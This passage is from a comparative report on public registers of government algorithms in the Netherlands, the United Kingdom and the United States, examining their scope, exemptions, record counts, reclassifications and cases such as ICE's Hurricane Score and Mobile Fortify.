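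The study covers only eight people and one tool, and the failures the researchers describe are scenarios they did not observe. But De Gemeente adopted a register early and opened its files to critics, so its entries are probably better than most. The study also suggests that publishing the assessments themselves would be an easy improvement. Readers of this assessment would have seen at once that nobody was counting Avola's errors.

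### Slow registration, wrong labels and new deadlines

In its February 2026 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens rated progress on registration as insufficient, the same mark as six months earlier. It criticized both the number of algorithms registered and authorities' choice of which ones to describe. Almost 20% of the entries that authorities added or changed between June and December 2025 concerned secure e-mail or software that blacks out names in documents, while only 15% concerned municipalities' core work in social services and care. Algorithms that several agencies run together in large, little-known partnerships were still hard to trace.

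The authority also credited the police with registering CATCH, their facial recognition system, and CAS, which predicts where crime is likely. The child protection board had added a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend, and Utrecht had added an algorithm that analyses the backgrounds of young people suspected of drug crime or at risk of being drawn into it. Cath and Jansen expected registers to omit contentious uses like these. The register still has few such entries. In July 2025 the justice and asylum ministries and all their agencies had 32 entries in total, six of them from the police and two from the immigration service, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025).

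Organisations also often label AI systems as mere algorithms, according to a summary of the report in MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). This matters because only AI systems can be high-risk under EU law, and ministries promised to register high-risk systems first. The tax authority and the customs service both reported that they had no high-risk systems, only impactful algorithms. That may be correct, but readers of the register cannot check it.

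The deadlines have moved later as the categories have widened. In August 2025 the cabinet conceded that the work was unfinished and pointed to its agreement that central government would register all high-risk systems by the end of the year (Nederlandse overheid, 2025). Each ministry set its own deadline for impactful algorithms. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken aimed for March 2026 and warned that its agencies were short of the technical staff needed for the work. The housing ministry chose the end of 2026, in a plan published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

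In July 2026 the government restated a similar deadline for the algorithms closest to the original scandal. By the end of 2026, central government is to register the tools it uses to select people for checks, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). Some entries will still be missing or incomplete, because authorities may withhold an entry, or leave out its risk indicators, if fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. Authorities must be able to justify an exemption, but the dashboard does not count exemptions, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are.

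Even a complete register would not tell a parent that a model had selected her file. In March 2025 parliament asked the government to inform people whenever automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The interior ministry accepted much of this in its reply that November (2025). It said that if an algorithm prompted the check that led to a decision, the decision letter must mention this and should preferably link to the register. It added that many agencies would have to make large changes to their systems and that some might not manage it. By July 2026 the government was waiting for a study of administrative law, due later that year, before deciding how to inform people individually. In the meantime it offered general information in the register and in agencies' privacy statements.

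## The United Kingdom's algorithmic transparency records

The United Kingdom's register is a searchable collection of records on GOV.UK, the government's website. In each record, a public body describes one algorithmic tool it uses, following a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government first published the standard in November 2021, tested it with volunteers, and made it compulsory for central government in February 2024. The Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), now runs it.

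### What members of the public asked for

In 2021 a small British panel asked for the kind of individual notice that the Dutch parliament requested four years later. For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research firm BritainThinks recruited 36 people to advise the government on the planned standard, and 32 finished. Over four weeks they discussed algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and then designed sample notices.

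Almost none of the panel had known that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set A-level grades in 2020. They thought the government should publish everything, but did not expect to read it unless something went wrong for them. They assumed that journalists and researchers would read it instead. BritainThinks concluded that publishing information online would do little for public trust, because few people would know to look for it, and that a letter, sign or local announcement would do more. The panel was too small and too deliberately varied to represent the public, but its guess about who would read registers has largely proved correct.

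The panel sorted the information into two tiers. Authorities would tell the people affected directly what the algorithm does, why the authority uses it and how to ask a question. They would publish everything else on a website. The government kept the two tiers but put both on the website, so the standard does not include the direct notice that BritainThinks had thought most likely to make a difference.

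### A sample record and a stopped benefit payment

In Tier 1 of a record, the authority gives the tool's name, a short description for a general reader, a web page and a contact address. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies, and covers who is accountable for the tool, any outside supplier, the data, how the tool is used in the decision, the impact assessments and the steps taken to reduce risks.

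The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a guide for officials who write records, includes an invented example about a council tool that assigns children to secondary schools. The council explains that the tool applies the published admissions criteria, such as family preferences, distance and special educational needs. It built the tool because assigning places was slow and appeals had occasionally exposed mistakes.

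A parent whose daughter missed out on a place would learn from this record that software made the allocation, which criteria it applied and where to write. But she would not learn what distance the tool calculated for her home, whether it took account of her daughter's special needs, or how close her daughter came to getting in. Her appeal would probably depend on those facts, which only the council could supply.

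The council also says that schools may later use travel time instead of distance. If they did and nobody updated the record, she could prepare her appeal around the wrong measure. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that public bodies are supposed to update a record after a substantive change but face no penalty if they don't.

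Even a complete record would probably help less with a fraud model. Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed in its annual accounts that a machine-learning algorithm was flagging benefit payments as potentially fraudulent and stopping them before they were paid. The department called this a pilot but planned to extend it, and had not published an analysis of how it affected different groups.

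If the DWP published a full record of that algorithm, a claimant whose payment had stopped could learn that the model existed, what it was for and whether staff reviewed its flags. The department would probably describe the data only in general terms, because the official guidance warns that too much detail could help people avoid a fraud check. The claimant would still not know whether the model or a clerk had stopped her payment. To learn that, she would need a notice like the one the 2021 panel wanted.

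### Which tools and bodies are in scope

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for a tool that has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or deals directly with the public. Significant influence includes assisting a decision, for example by scoring or sorting cases, so a tool is still in scope if an official signs off the result. Pilots also need records, but models that inform general policy, such as forecasts of demand for a service, usually do not.

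Whether a department needs a record depends on how it uses the software. It doesn't need one if it uses the software to convert handwriting to text for an archive, but it does if it uses the same software to read application forms, because the software might misread some people's handwriting more than others' and hurt their chances.

Summaries are harder to classify. Using Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings is out of scope when civil servants do it on their own initiative. A tool that summarises text from members of the public for officials to use in making decisions is in scope. The Home Office's asylum interview summariser seems to belong in the second group, yet it has no record. If a caseworker pasted a claimant's evidence into Copilot, the output would influence the decision in the same way, so under the test that use should probably count as well. But no team owns that use, so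 it is unclear who would write the record.

The requirement covers every government department, as well as *arm's-length bodies* (agencies and other organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Organisations outside the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies, are exempt. For councils and police forces the standard is only a recommendation, so a police force can use facial recognition without publishing a record of it. Some councils and forces have published records anyway, including Camden Council and West Midlands Police.

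### Exemptions that authorities grant themselves

Officials decide what to leave out of a record by imagining a freedom-of-information request for the full version. They may remove whatever they would refuse to release, such as details that could harm national security, law enforcement or a supplier's commercial interests, or that could help people game the tool.

The government usually prefers authorities to make an answer vaguer rather than delete it, for instance by naming a type of data instead of its source. If they remove an answer, it recommends that they mark the field as exempt and say why. One of its two model entries is only "EXEMPT: National security", which gives readers almost nothing to question. In rare cases an authority would refuse even to confirm that a tool exists, so it publishes no record and readers cannot count such cases.

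A person whose real request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information, but nobody can complain about the answer to the imaginary request because nobody made it. The ATRS team offers advice and feedback on drafts, but Pi and colleagues describe the records as self-declared, with no regulator reviewing them. If a record makes a reader suspect that an authority has hidden too much, the reader can still send a real request.

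The government is stricter about commercial secrecy. It says companies that sell tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and that buyers should tell them so when inviting bids.

Before an authority publishes a record, its legal and communications teams and senior managers may all have to clear it. The guidance advises authorities to expect media attention, particularly if the public has not heard of the tool before, and to prepare answers for the press. That advice is sensible, but the clearance process leaves the decision to publish partly to the people who would have to deal with any bad press.

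### Enforcement through spending approval

The standard that requires the records is "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement", according to the minister Ian Murray (2026) in *Government Departments*, a written answer to a parliamentary question. The government enforces it partly through its controls on digital spending. Before receiving money for an in-scope tool, a team must commit to publishing a record. DSIT added this requirement to the spending guidance in February 2025, according to the trade publication PublicTechnology.

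That check is well timed, because a department has most reason to cooperate while it is waiting for money, but the team only has to promise a record at that point. A team that needs no new money avoids the check, for example if its own analysts build the model or a supplier adds AI to software the department already licenses.

Companies in China must register public-facing services such as chatbots and recommendation engines with the regulator before launch, and failing to do so can block the launch. The Chinese public sees only a short summary, while British readers get the whole record apart from exemptions, though nobody with legal powers has checked it. China's rules apply to companies and not to the state's own decisions, so Pi and colleagues' comparison is more useful for understanding how to enforce a register than what a government will disclose about itself.

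### How many records there are

| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
| Spring 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | 136 |

Public bodies published seven records in the standard's first two and a half years. Writing one takes about three to five hours once the information has been gathered, so the form itself probably doesn't explain the low number. According to Computer Weekly, the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported in March 2024 that only eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the standard.

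Publication sped up after the government settled the scope and exemptions in December 2024. By February 2025, PublicTechnology had counted almost 30 new records from central government in two months. The May 2025 figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and the July figure comes from the minister Feryal Clark (2025) in *Public Sector*. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives the figure of 125.

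Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* gives the latest total, 136 records from 73 public bodies. A consultancy copied every record from GOV.UK to produce the count. DSIT and the DWP had published six each, and no body had published more.

The tools vary widely in how much they affect people. One record describes the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer. Others cover a tool that automatically issues energy-bill rebates to vulnerable households, one that helps inspectors choose which garages to visit, and one that Camden Council uses to find tenants who are falling behind on rent. Camden says its tool helps it offer support early, but tenants might reasonably want to know whether the council also uses the results to chase arrears.

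### "All currently identified in-scope algorithmic tools"

The Government Digital Service (GDS) says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for "all currently identified in-scope algorithmic tools (as of March 2025)", not counting arm's-length bodies. This may well be true, but it does not follow that the records give a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, as GDS also claims.

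The claim leaves out arm's-length bodies, which account for a large part of the government's contact with the public. HM Prisons and Probation Service and HM Land Registry are both arm's-length bodies, and the government's own policy gives both as examples of organisations that must publish. The claim therefore does not cover decisions about prisoners and people on probation, which are among the most serious the state makes. The cut-off date also excludes any tool that a department adopted after March 2025, when governments were taking up AI quickly.

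Departments have published records for 100% of identified tools, but they do the identifying themselves. Each department maps its own tools and judges which are in scope, under a single named official who relies on colleagues to mention what they use. If colleagues don't mention a tool, it is not identified, and the figure stays at 100% even though the tool has no record.

Nobody in government holds a longer list to check the ATRS records against. In January 2026, an MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government, and Murray replied that no single mandated mechanism counted them all. Eleven days before that reply, when asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray had pointed to the ATRS records.

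An outsider can conclude little from a missing record, such as the one for the asylum summariser. The Home Office may not have identified the tool by March 2025, or it may have judged it out of scope or exempt. Any of these would be consistent with the government's claim.

### The Public Law Project's list

The Public Law Project, a charity, started a fuller list before the government did. Its database, described in *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), opened in February 2023 with 41 tools and had 55 by that October. In March 2024 the official collection had seven records. The charity built its database partly from freedom-of-information requests and concentrated on tools that affect policing, benefits and immigration.

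The official collection is now more than twice as long as the charity's, whose total had not changed by 2025. The government has certainly adopted more tools than the charity has listed, so the charity's total probably stayed the same because finding tools one request at a time is slow. The totals are a poor guide to which list would be more useful to someone challenging a decision, because the charity looked for contentious tools, while the official total includes things like the weather computer.

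Welfare gives a slightly better comparison. Counsel counted nine welfare tools in September 2025, and the DWP had published six records almost a year later. The two lists may describe different tools, and some tools may have been retired since, so the difference does not prove that three records are missing. Measuring the gap would require matching the lists tool by tool.

The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* argues that British disclosure had improved only slightly since late 2024, when the Guardian reported that many departments had listed nothing. It also argues that high-risk systems known to civil society groups were still a problem. It wrongly describes the British disclosure requirement as a legal duty, an easy mistake because the government calls it mandatory, and this makes the register sound better protected than it is.

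### Parliament's criticism and the trust evaluation

In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, warned in *Use of AI in Government* that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. It noted that 33 records had been published by that January, and doubted whether DSIT had enough leverage over other departments to change much.

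DSIT agreed that there should be more records. It said that publication had sped up and that the faster pace would continue, as it did. When the MPs asked how citizens could challenge AI-assisted decisions, it cited provisions on redress for automated decisions in a data bill then before Parliament. It accepted that it had more to do to be "demonstrably trustworthy", and promised technical standards and tighter spending controls for high-risk AI.

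The Public Accounts Committee asked for an update within six months on departments' compliance. The government replied formally in July and September 2025, and DSIT's most senior official wrote again that November, according to the committee's list of publications.

The committee also criticised the DWP's secrecy about its use of data analytics and recommended that the department report to Parliament every year. The Public Law Project welcomed the criticism but thought the recommendation too weak.

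In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. According to its public roadmap, it analysed published records and gained "insights" for future reporting, but the roadmap includes no findings. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but not whether people trust the government more after reading one, or whether anyone affected by a tool has read its record. Public bodies could test readership by printing the web address of a tool's record in the decision letters the tool influences, and counting how many people look it up.

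## The United States federal inventory of AI uses

US law requires nearly every federal agency to publish an annual list of its AI uses, whereas Britain publishes its records under a government policy that ministers could drop. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, combines the US lists into one public file.

Each entry describes a *use case*, which is one purpose that AI serves in one part of an agency, so a single product can have several entries. The Justice Department, for example, has two entries called "Thomson Reuters CLEAR" because two of its bureaus use that product.

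### Legal basis and yearly cycle

The inventory began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. Two years later, Congress made the inventory a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act, so a president can no longer end it by revoking the order. The current rules on risk come from an OMB memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cites the order, the act and M-25-21 as its authority.

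Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement and publish the reason.

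Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions about AI use, agencies submit their answers and post a public version on their own websites, and OMB publishes the combined file. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the 2025 round. Agencies had to submit by 22 December 2025 and publish by 28 January 2026, and OMB published the combined file in April.

FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* describes the first few inventories as full of inconsistencies and delays, with some errors. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, told 15 agencies to correct their inventories.

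### What the law leaves out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory, so the Defense Department does not have to list Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Press reports also name over-reliance on AI among the causes of a strike that killed about 120 children at a school.

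Other agencies may leave out national security systems and basic or applied research. They must still include research that produces a tool for the agency's own use or in which AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that the inventory does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Its staff used AI to help select contracts for cancellation.

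Agencies can also withhold a use from the public list on any grounds that would let them refuse a freedom-of-information request. OMB forbids them to do so to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. If an agency has waived a safeguard for withheld uses, it must still publish the number of those uses. This improves on the British rules, which give readers no way to count the tools that an authority refuses to confirm, but the published number covers only uses with a waiver.

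### Why reports give growth of both 105% and 70%

| Inventory year | Entries | Fields per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

News reports disagree about how much the inventory grew in 2025 because they start from different totals for 2024. When OMB first published the 2024 inventory that December, FedScoop counted 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. The final file listed 2,133 from 41 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) report a 105% increase from the first count. Brookings and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* report an increase of about 69% from the final one. The lower figure is correct because it compares two complete files.

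But even 69% does not measure growth in the use of AI, because part of the increase came from NASA listing research projects that it had previously left out. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, though its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, the inventory grew by 51%.

The total also includes systems that nobody is using yet and systems that agencies have abandoned. Global Government Forum counted 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or were piloting, half of the inventory. An entry might cover a single office's experiment or a tool that thousands of people use every day. Clare Martorana, the federal government's chief information officer at the time, was therefore wrong to conclude in *AI in Action* (2025) that the 2024 rise meant agencies had "more than doubled their AI use".

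### Matching entries without lasting identifiers

Following the same system from one inventory to the next is a better way to learn what changed, and Das and colleagues did this in their November 2026 study. Matching the entries was hard because the 2024 file had no column for identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 identifiers had different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no identifier. Agencies also rename their systems.

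The researchers began by pairing entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or almost exactly, which linked 1,162 uses between 2024 and 2025. For the remaining entries, they scored every possible pair within an agency from 0 to 1:

score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

An algorithm then chose the best set of one-to-one pairs. The lead researcher read the 186 pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had similar enough titles or descriptions, and accepted 170 of them.

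The reading was necessary because correct and incorrect matches had similar scores. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51, and the researcher accepted them as the same system. "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 but were clearly different tools with similar names.

The matching linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, and 150 across all three years. It found no match for 801 entries from 2024. Agencies may have dropped those systems, merged them or renamed them so heavily that they could not be matched, so the study cannot show how many federal AI systems ended that year. Das and colleagues also had no reference list of correct matches to test their method on, though Brookings matched entries separately and got very similar results on the main question below.

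### Questions that disappeared

The 2025 inventory had 26 fewer fields than the 2024 one. Some of the losses matter little to the public, such as how long a team had waited for developer tools. But OMB also dropped the questions about:

- whether the AI could take a significant action without direct human involvement
- whether the agency told people that it was using AI
- whether people could opt out and deal with a human
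- what the agency had done to find and reduce differences in accuracy between demographic groups

OMB also added some useful questions, including who the vendor was, whether operators had training and why an agency had classified a use as it did. It replaced some free-text answers with fixed choices, which helped raise the share of entries naming a technique from 44% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. The answers became less detailed, though, because an agency that might have written "convolutional neural networks" in 2023 could only pick an option such as "computer vision" in 2025.

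### Uses that left the top category

Agencies classify their own systems, and the classification determines how much else they must disclose. In 2024 agencies had to answer extra questions about uses that were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In 2025 OMB merged these into a single high-impact category and asked about safeguards only for high-impact uses in full deployment.

Das and colleagues linked 272 uses in the top categories of the 2024 inventory to entries in the 2025 inventory. In 2025 agencies classified 228 of them as high-impact and moved the other 44, about one in six, out of the top category. Brookings matched uses by agency and name and found that 175 stayed and 32 moved, nearly the same proportion.

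Agencies labelled 16 of the 44 systems "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written reason. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them. Agencies therefore have to explain less when they lower a system's classification further.

The written reasons were often of little use. Agencies gave reasons for setting aside the presumption of high impact in 109 entries of the 2025 file, but used only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used one sentence, which repeated the definition, for all 32 of its entries. One of these was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had called rights-impacting the year before, when it described the system's outputs in identical words.

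Some of the 44 changes may have been correct. Agencies also moved 13 linked uses the other way, from neither 2024 category to high-impact. But the labels are inconsistent even within a department. The Justice Department's 2025 list includes PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice, as high-impact under the Office of Justice Programs and as not high-impact under the Bureau of Prisons.

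Much of the trouble comes from the words "principal basis". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be hard to tell whether an output is the main basis for a decision when a person also considers it. It would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. The problem did not start with the Trump administration. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already classifying uses as not rights-impacting because a person reviewed the output. Agencies are using human sign-off, whose value Green questioned, to avoid describing how the human review works.

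### Blank answers and erased ones

Agencies often failed to answer the safeguard questions even for uses they did call high-impact. They left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of the deployed high-impact uses and reported established operator training for only 18%. The Justice Department described training as in progress for all its entries, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) left the training question blank for all of its own. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least one required answer.

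These figures come from OMB's combined file of April 2026, and some agencies finished the work late. Das and colleagues note later news reports that the VA completed its answers for most uses after the deadline and moved the rest to categories that do not require them. The file does not distinguish agencies that ignored a question from those still working on it.

To see whether answers persisted from 2024 to 2025, the researchers compared only questions that an agency had to answer about the same use in both years. They focused on how the agency had obtained the system, what data it used, whether it involved personal information and whether it had security approval. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers in 2025, and the VA accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. Changes in the inventory therefore depended more on who filled in the forms than on the AI itself.

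One of the systems the VA disclosed less about in 2025 was its Care Assessment Needs Score. In 2024 the department listed the patient data behind the score, including diagnoses, laboratory results and medications, and stated that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left all of these answers blank. A researcher checking whether the score treats Black and white veterans equally would have to know that the 2024 file existed and go back to it.

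The study has even less data for comparing safeguards between the two years. Agencies had to answer the question about an impact assessment in both years for only 26 linked uses, and nine of those no longer had an answer in 2025.

Das and colleagues call the result "palimpsestic accountability", after palimpsests, manuscripts that people scraped clean and wrote on again. The study's main limit is that it relies entirely on what agencies wrote, so it cannot show whether an agency that left answers blank had neglected its safeguards or only failed to report them. The researchers also read only the higher-risk entries closely.

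### Hurricane Score, from entry to retirement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that detains and deports people, began using an algorithm called Hurricane Score in February 2019 on people in its Alternatives to Detention programme. These people live in the community while their immigration cases continue, and ICE monitors them through GPS trackers or a phone app with facial matching and location tracking. Nearly 200,000 people were in the programme in late 2024.

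The *Hurricane Score* entry in DHS's 2025 inventory explains fairly clearly how the tool worked. ICE trained a statistical model on closed cases to find patterns among people who had absconded. When an officer reviewed someone's case, the officer or an analyst entered details from the file, and the model rated the person's risk of absconding from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. The officer could consider the score, along with other factors, when deciding whether to tighten or relax the person's supervision.

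Some of the score's inputs were public before the 2024 inventory came out. In October 2024 Eric Hysen, then the chief AI officer at DHS, described them in a letter to the campaign group Just Futures Law. Parvini, Burke and Bedayn (2024), in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*, report that they included the person's number of violations, their time in the programme and whether they had a travel document. Hysen insisted that the score only informed the people who made the decisions.

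In December 2024, members of Congress asked DHS to suspend or cancel tools including Hurricane Score until proper guidelines were in place (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024). They cited immigration advocacy groups as their source.

ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists the 2024 entry as rights-impacting and deployed. In 2025, DHS kept the tool in the top category but gave different answers.

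| Question | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Possible errors | False positives and bias | False positives only |
| Demographic inputs | Included country of origin | Sex or gender, and age |
| Challenging a result | Established process for fallback and escalation | No appeal, because law, operational limits or government-wide guidance rules it out |

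According to Das and colleagues, DHS explained none of these changes. ICE may have removed country of origin from the model, which would be a real improvement, or someone may have filled in the form differently. The answer on appeals is also unclear because it is a multiple-choice option that combines three possible reasons. If the reason was a law, only Congress could change it, but ICE could have fixed an operational limit.

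Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* bases its finding that DHS would not tell the person or their lawyer about the AI's output on the 2024 entry. OMB did not ask about notice in 2025, so this detail also disappeared.

A man whom ICE fitted with a GPS tracker after a case review could have learned from the 2025 entry that he could not appeal the score, but he could not have found his own score there.

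Hurricane Score was one of the better-documented systems. DHS reported that it had tested the model, assessed its impact, monitored it and trained its operators, and few agencies reported doing all of this for their high-impact uses. But the department's own chief AI officer carried out the independent review, and DHS answered "not applicable" to the question about a fail-safe.

In July 2026 DHS updated its inventory and marked Hurricane Score as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped officers as ICE intended. ICE might also have replaced it, or stopped using it because of the criticism. The retirement does not show whether ICE reconsidered the supervision of people who had received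 high scores. Under OMB's 2025 rules an agency has to list a retired use only once more, so Hurricane Score could disappear from the inventory after the next round.

### The separate file for off-the-shelf products

In 2024, agencies had to say for each AI use whether it was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, OMB moved ordinary commercial products to a separate file, where each agency reports only whether it uses commercial AI for each of 20 tasks, such as drafting documents, sorting e-mail or generating code. OMB argues that reporting every instance individually would be impracticable, which is hard to dispute when every employee has an AI assistant on their computer.

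In this file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. None had to describe what staff used it for, what data they entered or who checked the results. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39% in 2024 to 87% in 2025. Some of that increase is real, but ticking one box for a whole agency is also much easier than writing an entry for each use.

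The list of 20 tasks includes summarising a lengthy report and transcribing or summarising a virtual interview, so an agency could report an official's use of Copilot to condense a claimant's evidence by ticking a box. OMB requires an individual entry for high-impact uses, but someone would have to notice the practice, as in Britain, and also decide that the summary was a principal basis for the decision.

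Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. This was probably the biggest change in federal AI use that year, but it added almost nothing to the inventory's 3,611 entries. The Energy Department voluntarily published estimated licence counts for each category of use. If every agency did this, readers could see how widely the products had spread, although not which decisions they had influenced.

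### Mobile Fortify and other discoveries

The inventory has been more useful for adding details about controversial systems than for revealing them. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets immigration agents compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. According to the magazine Reason, the news site 404 Media revealed the app's existence from internal ICE e-mails. DHS added the app to its inventory in January 2026, about eight months after agents began using it.

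Reporters still learned new things from the entries. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that both ICE and Customs and Border Protection had listed the app as high-impact. ICE was already using it in the field but had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring harm. It also had no fail-safe and no appeal process for people the app misidentified. Reporters could therefore cite the agency's own answers when asking why agents were using the app without those protections.

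The same release was the first in which DHS named Palantir as a supplier of its AI. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants to help officers build leads. DHS decided that the tool was not high-impact because it outputs only addresses. This argument is weak because officers may go to those addresses to make arrests, and a wrong address could send them to a stranger's home. But critics could raise this objection only because DHS had published its reasoning.

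Reporters have also used the inventory to see where agencies concentrate their AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses at DHS, 86 of them for law enforcement, and found that ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year. FedScoop found two tools at the Department of Health and Human Services that check grants and job descriptions for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

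The July 2026 update to the DHS inventory revealed more, partly because reporters could compare it with the January version:

- ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but had listed it as not yet deployed.
- CBP lowered the classification of an identity-checking app for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard answers it had already published.
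- ICE moved a licence-plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot", which exempts it from most safeguard requirements, and deleted those answers too.
- The Transportation Security Administration removed its entry for a customer-service assistant without explanation.

The year's delay in listing the translation tool is probably the most serious of these, because a mistake in an immigration interview can badly damage a person's case. Anyone interviewed that year who checked the inventory would have wrongly concluded that ICE was not using the tool.

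### The agencies' defence

Agencies have reasonable answers to some of the criticism. Hysen (2024), writing in *AI at DHS* before Hurricane Score's retirement, pointed out that DHS had gone beyond the government-wide requirements. Hysen counted 158 active uses, compared with 67 in the department's 2023 inventory, and described 54 fields for each use instead of 17. Publishing this much gives critics more to find. The July 2026 revisions are public because DHS updated its list mid-year, which OMB encourages, and other agencies may have made similar changes without anyone noticing.

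NASA told FedScoop that it had assessed all its AI uses and that most were research projects, which would explain why only one was high-impact. Friedler said the VA might still be taking the same care over its systems and have chosen to publish less about them, but the missing detail made her less confident of that.

The lack of checking is harder to excuse. GAO recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of what it submits to the inventory. DHS agreed, but GAO's website lists the recommendation as open. OMB reviews whether agencies have filled in the required fields, but that review would not reveal that a translation tool had been in use for months.

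### Linking the inventory to other federal records

The government publishes other documents about many of the same systems. Under the Privacy Act, an agency must issue a *system-of-records notice* when it keeps files on people that staff can look up by name or number. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it must usually submit an *information-collection request* to OMB before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions. Someone investigating an immigration tool could in principle use the request to see what the forms ask, the notice to see who may share the answers, and the inventory to see which AI system processes them.

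In *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie and others, 2026), Friedler and four colleagues tested how well this works by comparing the inventory with both kinds of document and matching its 2024 entries to those of 2025. According to Das and colleagues' summary, the work was difficult because the systems had no lasting identifiers, the documents described them at different levels of detail, and the inventory came out only once a year. For instance, a single privacy notice might cover a whole database, while the inventory lists each AI tool that draws on it.

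Das and colleagues recommend four changes to the inventory itself:

- **Keep the history.** Give every use a permanent public identifier, keep old answers visible and publish a log of changed questions.
- **Explain every reclassification.** State the old and new categories, who decided, on what evidence, and whether the system itself had changed.
- **Distinguish between missing answers.** Show whether an agency skipped a question, is still working on it, no longer has to answer or is withholding the answer by law.
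- **Describe human oversight in practice.** Say when the review happens, what the reviewer sees, how much time and training they have, and whether they can reject the output.

Describing oversight properly would take the most work, since agencies would have to find out how their staff use each tool. Publishing permanent identifiers should be the easiest change. OMB already collects an identifier for each use and forbids agencies to reuse one after a system retires, but it lets them delete that column before publishing.

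## Canada's AI register and its visa decisions

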